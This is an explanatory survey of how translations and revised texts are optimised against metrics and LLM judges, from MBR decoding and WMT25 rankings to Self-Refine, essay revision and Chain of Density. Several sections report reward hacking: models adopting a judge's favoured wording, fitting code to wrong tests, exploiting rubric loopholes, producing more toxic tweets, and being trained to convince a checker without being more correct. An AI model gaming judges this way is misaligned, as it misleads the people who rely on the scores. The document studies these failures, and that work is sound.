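Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the translation with the highest average similarity to a set of reference translations, as scored by the metric. Jinnai and colleagues added this similarity term to a reward score, but here it is used alone. "Risk" means the expected loss from picking a bad translation, and maximising the average score minimises it. Ideally the references would include everything a competent human translator might write, but in practice they are the model's own samples, so a translation can score well by repeating a mistake that most of them share.

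Suppose the source is "Der Zug fährt erst um neun", which means that the train doesn't leave until nine. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train doesn't leave until nine" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B: "The train leaves at nine" | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| C: "The train drives first at nine" | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

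MBR picks B, which is close to A in meaning and to C in wording. B is a safe choice, but it lacks the "not until" that only A has. QE reranking picks A if the metric detects that difference. But if a flaw in the QE metric gave C a score of 0.95, reranking would pick C no matter how much it differed from the other candidates. MBR gives some protection against this because C would also have to resemble the others to be picked.

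MBR is also much more expensive. With 1,000 candidates, QE reranking needs 1,000 scores for each source sentence and MBR needs a million.

### What professional translators found

To test MBR, Freitag and colleagues trained models to translate between English and German in both directions, drew 1,000 samples for each sentence, and selected among them with several metrics. One was BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a candidate with a reference. Nine professional translators then marked the errors in the selected translations. A major error counted 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so a lower total is better.

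These are the English-to-German results, with all automatic scores computed against a separate human reference:

| Translation | Errors (lower is better) | BLEURT v0.1 | BLEURT v0.2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 0.388 | 37.1 | 75.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam search | 2.030 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 23.4 | 70.5 | 34.7 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 1.571 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 29.2 |
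| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 1.661 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 25.4 |

Choosing translations with either version of BLEURT reduced the error total by about a fifth compared with beam search, a statistically reliable difference. From German to English, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 also lowered the total by about a fifth, from 0.345 to 0.272. Errors were rarer in that direction to begin with, and even beam search had a lower total than the human translation (0.447).

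So selecting translations with a learned metric can improve their quality as judged by professionals, but the choice of metric matters a good deal. YiSi, which compares the meanings of words but was not trained on human ratings, produced worse English-to-German translations than beam search did (2.445). These systems also date from 2021. Today's large language models make fewer errors, so selection has fewer to remove.

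### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the same procedure to look for weaknesses in the metric itself. If a metric overlooks certain errors, using it to choose among many candidates should expose those errors. They drew 100 samples for each sentence, again between English and German, and chose among them with two versions of COMET.

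Amrhein and Sennrich found that minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with COMET sometimes chose a translation with a wrong number or name even though most of the samples had it right. In one German source sentence, Green left a band in 1970, three years after its founding, but MBR chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In another case, it changed the name of the Algerian president from Tebboune to "Tebboene".

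To measure how common the problem was, they automatically extracted the numbers from sources and translations, then checked the mismatches by hand to exclude harmless ones such as "15" for "fifteen". The share of genuine number errors was 4.4% with BLEU as the selection metric and 4.6% with chrF++, which counts shared sequences of characters and words. It was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. The 2021 version was trained on more detailed human annotation of errors, so a newer metric with better training data isn't necessarily safer to optimise.

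However, in a 2021 competition between metrics, COMET usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich reply that a real pool of candidates seldom contains both a perfect translation and a copy that differs by one digit. Candidates differ in many ways, so a metric has to weigh a wrong year against, say, an awkward verb, and COMET gave the wrong year too little weight. One likely reason is that it compresses each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing them, and changing one digit probably alters that list very little.

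Their repair only partly worked. They retrained COMET on artificial examples of such errors and measured how well numbers in the selected translations matched the source, using an F-score like the one for ROUGE. From German to English, the score rose from 90.3 to 92.7, still well below the 95.9 that beam search reached without any metric.

### Universal translations

In the extreme case, a metric gives the same text a high score as a translation of any sentence. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) reported such texts for BLEURT. It studied metrics through minimum risk training, which trains a translation model to produce output that the metric scores highly.

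Translations that score well against any reference would defeat the protection that MBR normally gets from comparing candidates. Suppose the train example had a fourth candidate, U, that has nothing to do with trains. U scores 0.85 with A, B or C as the reference, but each of them scores only 0.30 with U as the reference. U's average is then 0.89 and B's falls to about 0.7, so MBR chooses U.

The danger arises mostly in training. An ordinary translation model is unlikely to produce the universal text in 1,000 attempts, which is consistent with Freitag and colleagues getting better translations when they used BLEURT to select them.

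The obvious countermeasure is to include mismatched sentences in the metric's training data. BLEURT v0.2 was trained on data that included random sentence pairs for a similar reason. But such examples cover only the mismatches that somebody thought to include, and an optimised translation model may produce others.

### Metrics that can no longer judge

Selecting translations by a metric's score favours those the metric overrates as well as good ones, so the score is not a fair measure of the selected translations' quality. In Freitag and colleagues' results, translations selected with BLEURT v0.1 scored 50.0 on that metric, compared with 37.1 for the human translator's, but professional raters gave them four times the human translator's error total.

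Scoring the selected translations with a second metric corrects only part of the overstated gain if the two metrics make similar errors. In the earlier model of selection, choosing the best of 16 raised the first metric's score by 2.50 and true quality by 1.25. If a second, equally accurate metric has errors that correlate at 0.5 with those of the first, its scores for the selected translations will rise by about 1.88, which overstates the improvement by half. Its scores would rise by the true 1.25 only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first.

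Translations selected with either version of BLEURT, v0.1 or v0.2, scored higher than the human translator's on the other version. Anyone using one version to check the other would have concluded that the machine translated better than people.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls the problem metric interference and studies it in MBR decoding and in filtering training data with a metric. Large gains on the interfering metric more often came with losses on other metrics and in human ratings. The distortion also affected metrics that correlate with the interfering one, which casts doubt on the common practice of checking results with a single different metric. The paper's proposed correction, MintAdjust, ranked systems and translations better than the uncorrected metric or the ensemble used in a 2024 competition. The paper also notes that little human evaluation data is available for studying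 the problem further.

The usual advice is to evaluate a system with a held-out metric, one that played no part in building it. That metric must be accurate as well as independent. BLEU has little in common with BLEURT, but it would have been misleading as the held-out metric in Freitag and colleagues' experiment. MBR with BLEURT v0.2 lowered the BLEU score from 34.3 to 25.4, yet professionals found fewer errors in the translations.

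### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) shows how much this matters among current systems. In 2025 the organisers first published an automatic ranking, AutoRank, in which 1 is the best value. For most languages it averaged five scores: two from LLM judges, two from learned metrics that use a reference, and one from a QE metric. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that AutoRank might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR. They cited *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) on how optimising for a metric can inflate scores beyond a system's real ability.

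LLM judges were included partly to reduce this bias. But developers soon start optimizing for a held-out metric if anyone can download it, and some participants had already used the same judging prompt as a reward for their own systems.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human results. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, had ranked first in the automatic evaluation in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human evaluation, finishing in the top group in 14 of those pairs. The table shows some of the pairs. A range such as 2–4 means that statistical tests could not separate the system from its neighbours. The rankings also include human translations.

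| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: AutoRank | Human rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AutoRank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean | 1.0 | 1–3 | 2.5 | 1–3 |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 2–4 | 4.0 | 6–11 |
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 2 | 3.4 | 1 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 2.5 | 2–4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 5.8 | 4 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from how Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained. Its developers used RL to raise its scores from a large version of XCOMET, a metric from the COMET family, and from an LLM judge. AutoRank included close variants of both, namely a smaller version of XCOMET and the same judging prompt run on other models. The organisers saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

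Despite the drop, Shy-hunyuan-MT did well in the human evaluation. Its human rank, or the top of its rank range, was fifth or better in 12 of the 16 language pairs, and it won 10 pairs among systems restricted to public data and at most 20 billion parameters. A system optimised for metrics can therefore translate very well, but the automatic ranking overstated how good this one was relative to its rivals.

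For Egyptian Arabic, however, the four systems with the best AutoRank all received human scores below 4 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, with an AutoRank of 6.7, received 77.0. According to Kocmi and colleagues, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and QE metrics probably wouldn't detect this because they usually aren't given the target language. CometKiwi, the QE metric in AutoRank, scored GPT-4.1 at 0.534 and a system called Yolu at 0.658, although human judges gave Yolu only 1.4. Using the wrong variety of Arabic isn't by itself a sign that anyone optimised for a metric, but a program that selects translations by CometKiwi would have no way to avoid it.

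*Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that did use selection guided by a quality metric (quality-aware decoding), along with preference training and other techniques. From English to Czech, it had the second-highest XCOMET score of all, but at least 29 systems did better with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and human raters placed it 17th to 19th of 20. From English to Italian, it had an AutoRank of 7.6 and came joint last among the 18 entries that people rated. Interference would produce a gap like this between metric scores and human ratings, but the system's other components make it impossible to say how much of the gap came from selection.

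The human rankings also contain errors. Annotators' scores for the same translations correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but at only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. In Serbian, some annotators marked whole segments as wrong only because they were in the Latin alphabet, and lowered the scores by very different amounts. The finding for Egyptian Arabic is therefore much more reliable than Shy-hunyuan-MT's exact rank in Japanese.

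Automatic scores also influenced which systems people evaluated, because the organisers could have people evaluate only about 18 systems per language pair and chose them by AutoRank. If the metrics underrated a system, people might never have evaluated it. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submission to the following year's competition except obviously bad outliers.

### Errors of meaning and errors of fluency

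Professional raters usually separate accuracy errors, such as mistranslations, from fluency errors, such as bad grammar. Only fluency errors directly affect readability. "Green left the band in 1980" is as easy to read as the correct sentence, and so is a sentence that misspells a president's name. Amrhein and Sennrich's results therefore show that selecting translations with COMET can make them less accurate, but they are little evidence of whether it makes them harder to follow. A universal translation is also mainly an accuracy error, although one in the middle of an article would also break the article's coherence.

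Most of the human scores combine the two kinds of error. Freitag and colleagues add them together in their totals, so a drop of a fifth does not by itself mean that the German became more readable. In 14 of the 16 WMT pairs, the annotators marked each error's location and severity but not its type.

One researcher re-annotated nine Serbian translations of each of 40 documents, marking errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages. About 3.5% of the words in Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations were in such idiomatic passages, roughly the same as for Gemini and not far below the human translator's 4.2%. Most of the other systems had about 1% or less. Training on metrics had not produced stilted prose in this sample. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most idiomatic wording (5.7%) but errors in 9.6% of its words, many of them in grammatical agreement. These results are suggestive at best because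 they come from a single annotator.

Marking errors can also miss qualities that matter to readers. The literary texts, which for English were two chapters of amateur fiction, received the highest human scores of any domain. But Kocmi and colleagues caution that an error-free translation may still lose the author's voice or the reader's enjoyment.

Coherence is most at risk, because AutoRank's metrics scored each paragraph separately. The organisers acknowledge that this could inflate the scores of systems that translate paragraph by paragraph and ignore the links between them. Choosing translations one paragraph at a time has the same weakness. The top-scoring candidate for one paragraph might call a ship's commander "the captain" and the top-scoring candidate for the next might use "the skipper", leaving the reader unsure whether they are the same person.

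## Revising a text repeatedly for a judge's score

Iterative refinement, unlike selection, lets the writer respond to criticism. The judge scores and comments on each draft, and the writer's prompt for the next version includes those comments. The judge is usually an LLM, often the same model as the writer with a different prompt.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave this loop its best-known form. One model does everything, using three prompts. The first asks for an initial output, y₀. The second asks for feedback on the current version, with examples that encourage the model to point to particular phrases and propose concrete changes. The third asks for a new version:

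yₜ₊₁ = M(refinement prompt, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Here M is the model, x is the task and fbₜ is the feedback on draft t. The prompt includes every earlier draft and its feedback so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal, or after four rounds.

Across seven tasks and three models, the average improvement over writing in a single pass was about 20 percentage points. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

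| Task | One pass | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies (% preferred) | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review (% preferred) | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Text that includes 20–30 given concepts (% coverage) | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Mathematics problems (% solved) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For the tasks judged by preference, people compared some of the outputs blind, and GPT-4 also acted as a judge. Madaan and colleagues reported a 71% correlation between its judgments and human preference for dialogue. But when GPT-4 also wrote the replies, its preference for the revised ones is weaker evidence than a human reader's.

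The model could only correct faults that it detected. In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and revision produced almost no gain. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source flagged wrong answers. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and zero with no feedback.

Most of the benefit came early. Averaged over the three models, concept coverage rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after the first round, 46.7 after the second and 49.7 after the third. But when the model was inventing acronyms, a revision could improve one aspect and make another worse, so Madaan and colleagues had the model score each aspect and used the scores to choose a version.

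### Optimising a score without training

Revising a text repeatedly for a judge's score changes the prompt but not the model's weights. By the third round, the prompt contains earlier drafts, their scores and a list of the judge's requirements, all of which affect which words are likely to come next. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats weights, selection and text as three places where a system can optimise the same faulty proxy. Best-of-n selection has a known limit on how far it can move the output. Limiting prompt length provides no useful equivalent, because one added line can change a model's behaviour completely.

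Wahi describes a production system in which a change to the standing instructions raised the rate at which a judge accepted the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The rate rose because the system had adopted the judge's favourite vocabulary, and its precision in identifying defects did not change. A fault like this in a saved prompt affects every later text, rather than just one as in an ordinary revision loop.

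The toy model from the section on selection also extends to revision. Suppose each rewrite changes a text's quality and the judge's error by independent random amounts, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, half the spread among separate drafts. The program keeps a rewrite only if its score is higher. Each round then adds an average of 0.28 to the score and 0.14 to quality, so ten rounds add 2.8 and 1.4. Choosing the best of 11 separate drafts would add 2.2 and 1.1. Fifty rounds add 14 and 7, while choosing the best of 51 drafts would add only 3.2 and 1.6, because each round of revision adds the same amount on average but each extra draft adds less than the one before.

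A real text can't be improved forever. The model doesn't cover the stage when the writer has run out of real improvements but can still find changes that the judge overrates. Overoptimisation can begin at that stage.

Real revisions also follow the judge's feedback rather than being random. If a judge asks for vivid sensory detail, the writer adds it in the next round, whether or not readers want it. Feedback can therefore help or harm a text more than selection can, depending on whether the feedback is good. *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models adapt their programs to incorrect test cases given as feedback, a form of metric exploitation called in-context reward hacking.

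### Five rounds of essay revision

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge's scores with human ratings at every stage of such a loop. They started from 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications, in a collection from 2019. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge. The judge commented on each essay and marked it from 1 to 10 on four items, then gave an overall mark:

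- conventions, meaning grammar and punctuation
- depth, meaning the development and originality of ideas
- details, meaning vividness and description
- style, meaning the writer's voice

In each of five rounds, the author received the comments and marks and rewrote the essay. Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could see one or three previous rounds of the dialogue. The four combinations produced 92 revision chains, or 460 rewritten essays, for each model.

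The researchers hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three annotators rated each essay using the same rubric as the LLM judge, and none of them saw two versions from the same chain. A second copy of the judge, the "offline" judge, also rated each essay separately, using the same rubric but without the dialogue history. Its scores did not affect the rewriting.

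With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Revision improved the essays' grammar, and human and judge scores both kept rising only on conventions. On ideas, detail and voice, human scores levelled off after one revision or declined in the last few.

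One published revision chain shows how this happens. A student's essay about a choral-speaking team whose members did not turn up for practice ended with a joke about the team's eventual success. After the first revision, the judge's feedback called for deeper reflection on the broader implications. GPT-3.5 reworded the opening paragraph, added two sentences after the joke about trust, leadership and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration", and changed nothing in between. The judge raised its marks for depth from 7 to 9 and for details from 8 to 9. In the next round, GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the mark for details from 9 to 7.

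The gap between judge and human scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same amount of history, and it was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different amounts. The gap was smaller for GPT-4. Human scores for its texts lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose in the later ones.

### Do author and judge share the same errors?

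Pan and colleagues suggest that because the author and the judge are the same model, they share the same weaknesses, and revision drifts towards texts that both overrate. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because their offline judge had the same weights yet rated the same essays much as people did. If the essays had exploited a fixed weakness in GPT-3.5, the offline judge should have overrated them too. The inflated scores must therefore have come at least partly from the dialogue.

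A simpler possibility is that the judge gave higher scores because the author had followed its feedback. Its prompt included both its earlier request for reflection and the reflection the author had added. Earlier scores in the prompt may also have made a higher one more likely. But this doesn't easily explain why the gap shrank when the judge and the author were given different amounts of history, since the judge still had some of it.

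That last result is less certain than it looks, because a significant gap in one setting and an insignificant gap in another do not show that the settings differ, and each setting had only 23 essays. Suppose that annotators' ratings of the same essay have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure). With three ratings per essay, a change of less than about half a point in the human average between two rounds of one setting could easily be due to chance.

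The experiment couldn't settle the question because it never used one model as the author and another as the judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, come closer to settling it, using newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with instructions to present the same science more favourably. In one arm, the model rewrote a paper, reviewed the result, then rewrote it again using its own review. Five AI reviewers then gave the final version new scores.

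On average, GPT-5.5 scored the papers it had rewritten itself 0.07 points lower than the originals, and those Opus 4.8 had rewritten 0.38 points higher. Using the same model as writer and judge gave no advantage here, which fits the result from the offline judge. However, this is only one pairing of models, and all the reviewers of the rewrites were AI systems.

### Self-bias in translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a related inflation that they call self-bias, the average difference between a model's score for its own text and the text's true score:

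bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (model's score for text i − true score of text i)

They ran a revision loop for up to ten rounds with six models. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, languages in which the models still made many errors. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with the same penalties for major and minor errors as in Freitag and colleagues' experiment. The program accepted a revision only if the model gave it a better score than the previous version.

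Xu and colleagues used BLEURT in place of human judges for most comparisons. BLEURT scores showed no real improvement in translation quality, even as GPT-4 and Gemini scored their own revisions higher and higher. BLEURT has its own weaknesses, so the human check matters, but it relied on a single graduate student, who scored Yoruba translations from before and after ten rounds of revision. Those scores also showed no measurable improvement. The models' bias toward their own output rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

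In one case the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are:

| GPT-4's version | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| "we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 |
| "we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 |

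The third version is as wrong as the first and still contradicts itself, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect score. Xu and colleagues also found that fluency and understandability, as measured by the learned metric UniEval, rose over the rounds. Similarly, in the essay results, grammar improved but little else did. Revision can therefore make a text smoother to read without making it more accurate or better argued.

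The same bias affects selection. When LLaMA2-7B chose the best of its own translations, its bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

### Side effects outside the score

A judge can also score one quality accurately while the text gets worse in another. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) had a model revise tweets to attract more engagement. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, the experiment used simulated readers in place of people, and the tweets also became more toxic. Scoring engagement better wouldn't have prevented this, because toxicity was not part of the objective.

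Added length is a more common side effect. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models revised research papers twice after receiving grades and feedback. When a model changed the file behind a criterion that had not received full marks, the mark rose in 47% of cases and fell in 6%. The median length of the papers grew from 3,600 words to 3,900 after the first revision and 4,300 after the second.

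Readers may not welcome additions even when they are sound. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) had people rate documents at ten points during a long series of edits by a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits but inserted so much text that the documents drifted from their original meaning and ratings fell. GPT-4o was correct less often but edited conservatively, and its improvements held up better. The models chose these edits themselves, so revision can go too far even without pressure from a judge.

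### Newer models and human readers

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with current models. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a study of 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT. In one experiment, a model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them, over three rounds. The paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length and gained many qualifications that had no basis in the original text.

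GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also retracted between 11% and 25% of the human authors' claims after a single round, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. When the models were asked only to polish the paragraph, again for three rounds, they made almost none of these changes, so the cause was the criticism rather than repetition alone.

Liao and colleagues tested readers' reactions by giving four PhD students 20 paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had rewritten once, rather than over three rounds. Each student saw only one version of any given paragraph, either polished or revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

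| Readers' average rating | Polished | Revised for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Flow (1–7) | 6.05 | 5.25 |
| Effort needed (1–7, higher is harder) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, preferred the versions revised for a reviewer. When GPT-6 Astra did the rewriting, they scored these versions 1.22 points higher overall on a 10-point scale. When another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications from rewrites by four models, the overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, since the score fell further when the model deleted more words.

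Some of the higher scores were deserved. Two annotators who checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers agreed that 18 of its changes were retractions, and both considered 13 of those justified. A text can become sounder and harder to read at the same time. But the AI reviewers also rated these rewrites as clearer, while the readers reported the opposite. Both annotators considered 36 of the 60 added qualifications they checked to be redundant. With only four readers, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the disagreement about clarity is a serious problem for anyone using such a score to improve readability.

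### Judges without the history

The easiest remedy is to score each version in a fresh prompt that leaves out the earlier drafts and comments. The main evidence for this comes from Jane Pan's offline judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) also reports that LLM judges score the same answer differently depending on the interaction they see around it, and that whether the score rises or falls varies between judges. It recommends comparing scores given with and without that context.

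However, the offline judge's scores never guided a revision, so the author could not optimise against it. If its comments had guided the revisions, the author might have come to exploit its weaknesses too, and its agreement with people might have declined, but this has not yet been tested.

A fresh prompt for the judge should leave out the revision history but still include the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studies judges that see a response without its requirements, such as a worked solution without the mathematics problem. Such a judge may approve a fluent text that answers the wrong question.

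### Judges from another model

There is only weak evidence that using a different model as the judge is an effective precaution. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), two GPT models rewrote 60 conference papers, and three models reviewed them. All three reviewers raised their scores more often than they lowered them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from another developer. The AI reviewers that favored GPT-6 Astra's qualifications weren't GPT models either.

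*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found the same kind of transfer after training, which applies stronger pressure than revision. It trained Gemma-3-12B to write mathematics solutions that Gemma itself would approve. In one run, the approval rate rose from 65% to 81%, while the share of correct answers slipped from 24.2% to 23.4%. Qwen3-4B, a model from another company, accepted 34.5% of the incorrect solutions before training and 61.7% afterwards. Gemma's approval rate rose in three of five runs. A checker that solved the problems without seeing the proposed solutions showed no such inflation.

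Models may also share a preference for machine-written prose. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, with significant differences on 2 of 11 dimensions, while an LLM judge strongly favoured the AI stories.

Giving the writer information it lacks helps more than changing the model. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 feedback from InstructScore, a model that had access to the correct translation and reported where the errors were without saying how to fix them. The human score for the rodent sentence improved from −11 to −2 and then −1. In practice, nobody has the correct translation in advance. For automated agents, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes an evaluator that runs outside the agent's session and checks databases and version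 histories directly. No such record exists for readability, so the equivalent check is to ask readers.

A flawed rubric misleads every judge that follows it. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) planted loopholes in the instructions for creative-writing and coding tasks, and models exploited them 50–70% of the time. Asking the model to criticise its first answer and then correct the instructions typically reduced the flaw by more than 90%. This works for faults visible in the rubric's wording, but probably not for preferences that exist only in the judge's behaviour.

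### When to stop

The evidence better supports limiting the number of rounds. In the essay experiment, human scores for some qualities stopped improving after one revision. *Writer-R1* (2026) found that most of the gain from revising against a rubric came within three rounds, with little beyond five. Li and colleagues, who also had models rewrite papers three times without feedback, saw gains shrink after the second pass. After the same number of passes, rewriting with a review wasn't reliably better than rewriting without one. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that repeated self-revision quickly settled into a form the model prefers and then changed only details such as punctuation.

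Most of these figures are scores from models, so they show when the score stopped rising, which may be well after the text stopped improving. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), the AI editor's scores for stories kept rising through the rounds with all five editor models tested, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop.

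Keeping every version is safer, because the loop can then return an earlier one. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that without a judge, answers became wordier and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Answers improved more steadily when a judge compared each new version with the previous one and could end the loop. An LLM judge may also do better comparing texts directly than scoring each one separately. In *MaRGen* (2025), the separate scores for 20 market-research reports all fell between 6.5 and 8.25, while scores built from pairwise comparisons correlated well with the average of two human reviewers.

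Revising only low-scoring texts can also make revision look more effective than it is. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that the average score of human-written papers rejected by AI reviewers rose from 5.66 to 6.02 after revision. But a noisy judge has often scored such papers too low, and their scores would tend to rise on a second reading even without revision. Li and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind, with rewriting tending to raise the scores of papers that started low and lower those of papers that started high. Having the judge score the unrevised papers again would show how much of the improvement came from the revision.

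## Optimising information density or reading grade

An LLM judge's ratings can rise during revision for reasons unrelated to the text. In contrast, the number of names in a summary or words in a sentence doesn't depend on who wrote the text or what drafts came before it. Counting also takes little compute, and a developer can see exactly what the program measures. However, it is uncertain how a count relates to readability, and that relation can change once a program starts to raise or lower the count.

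### Chain of Density

Chain of Density is a prompt for packing more information into a summary without making it longer. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) used it with GPT-4 to summarise 100 news articles. The prompt has the model first write a deliberately vague summary of about 80 words, padded with phrases such as "this article discusses". The model then rewrites the summary to add one to three missing entities, which are short, specific details such as people, places or organisations. It must keep every earlier entity and the same word count. The model repeats this step until it has five versions, including the padded one, all in a single response and without a judge.

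Density here means the number of entities per token, where tokens are roughly words and punctuation marks. The four raters were the paper's first four authors. Each saw the article alongside the five versions, which were in random order, and chose a favourite. GPT-4 separately rated every version from 1 to 5.

| Version | Tokens | Entities | Entities per token | First-place votes | GPT-4: informative | GPT-4: coherent |
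|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| Step 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| Step 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| Step 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| Step 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |
| Human summary | 60 | 8.8 | 0.151 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 70 | 8.5 | 0.122 | – | – | – |

The middle versions did best because the first additions can replace filler. Between steps 1 and 2, GPT-4 added more than two entities and still cut five tokens. After that, each new detail has to fit into sentences that are already full, and the remaining details tend to matter less to the story. One summary reported a cyberattack on the French network TV5Monde, which its director, Yves Bigot, had confirmed. The next step shortened this to "TV5Monde, under a cyberattack confirmed by director Yves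 Bigot, lost control" to make room for the network's audience figures and a Belgian partnership. Raters preferred the earlier version. But in a summary about a disputed football penalty, they preferred the denser version, which added Liverpool's goalscorers and shortened "a potential route back into the game" to "a comeback".

Adams and colleagues put the preferred density at about 0.15, close to that of human summaries, because the median vote fell on step 3. This figure is rough, since the most popular single step was the second, at 0.129, which is nearer to what GPT-4 writes with an ordinary prompt. The raters didn't vote on the human or ordinary summaries, so the comparison with them is indirect. They also had the article to refer to, which probably made the dense versions easier to follow than they would be for someone new to the story.

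The raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.112). Their average preference for medium density may therefore hide differences in what readers want or in which density suits each article.

GPT-4's overall rating peaked at step 4, and the highest correlation between its overall ratings and human preferences was only 0.31. Its coherence rating fell at every step, so a developer relying on that score alone would have chosen the padded version that people liked least. Maximising density wouldn't make sense either, since a bare list of names would score higher than every summary in the table. A count like this is more useful as a target, which a developer can set by asking readers.

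### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

The best-known countable target for readability is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

This sentence has 24 words and 36 syllables: "The committee that approved the bridge in March has now ordered the engineers to explain why the cost of concrete doubled before building began." At 1.5 syllables per word, its reading grade is 9.36 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 11.5.

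Putting a full stop after every eighth word gives "The committee that approved the bridge in March. Has now ordered the engineers to explain why. The cost of concrete doubled before building began." The words are the same, but the first term falls to 3.12 and the grade to 5.2. The first two sentences are now fragments, and it is no longer clear what the engineers must explain.

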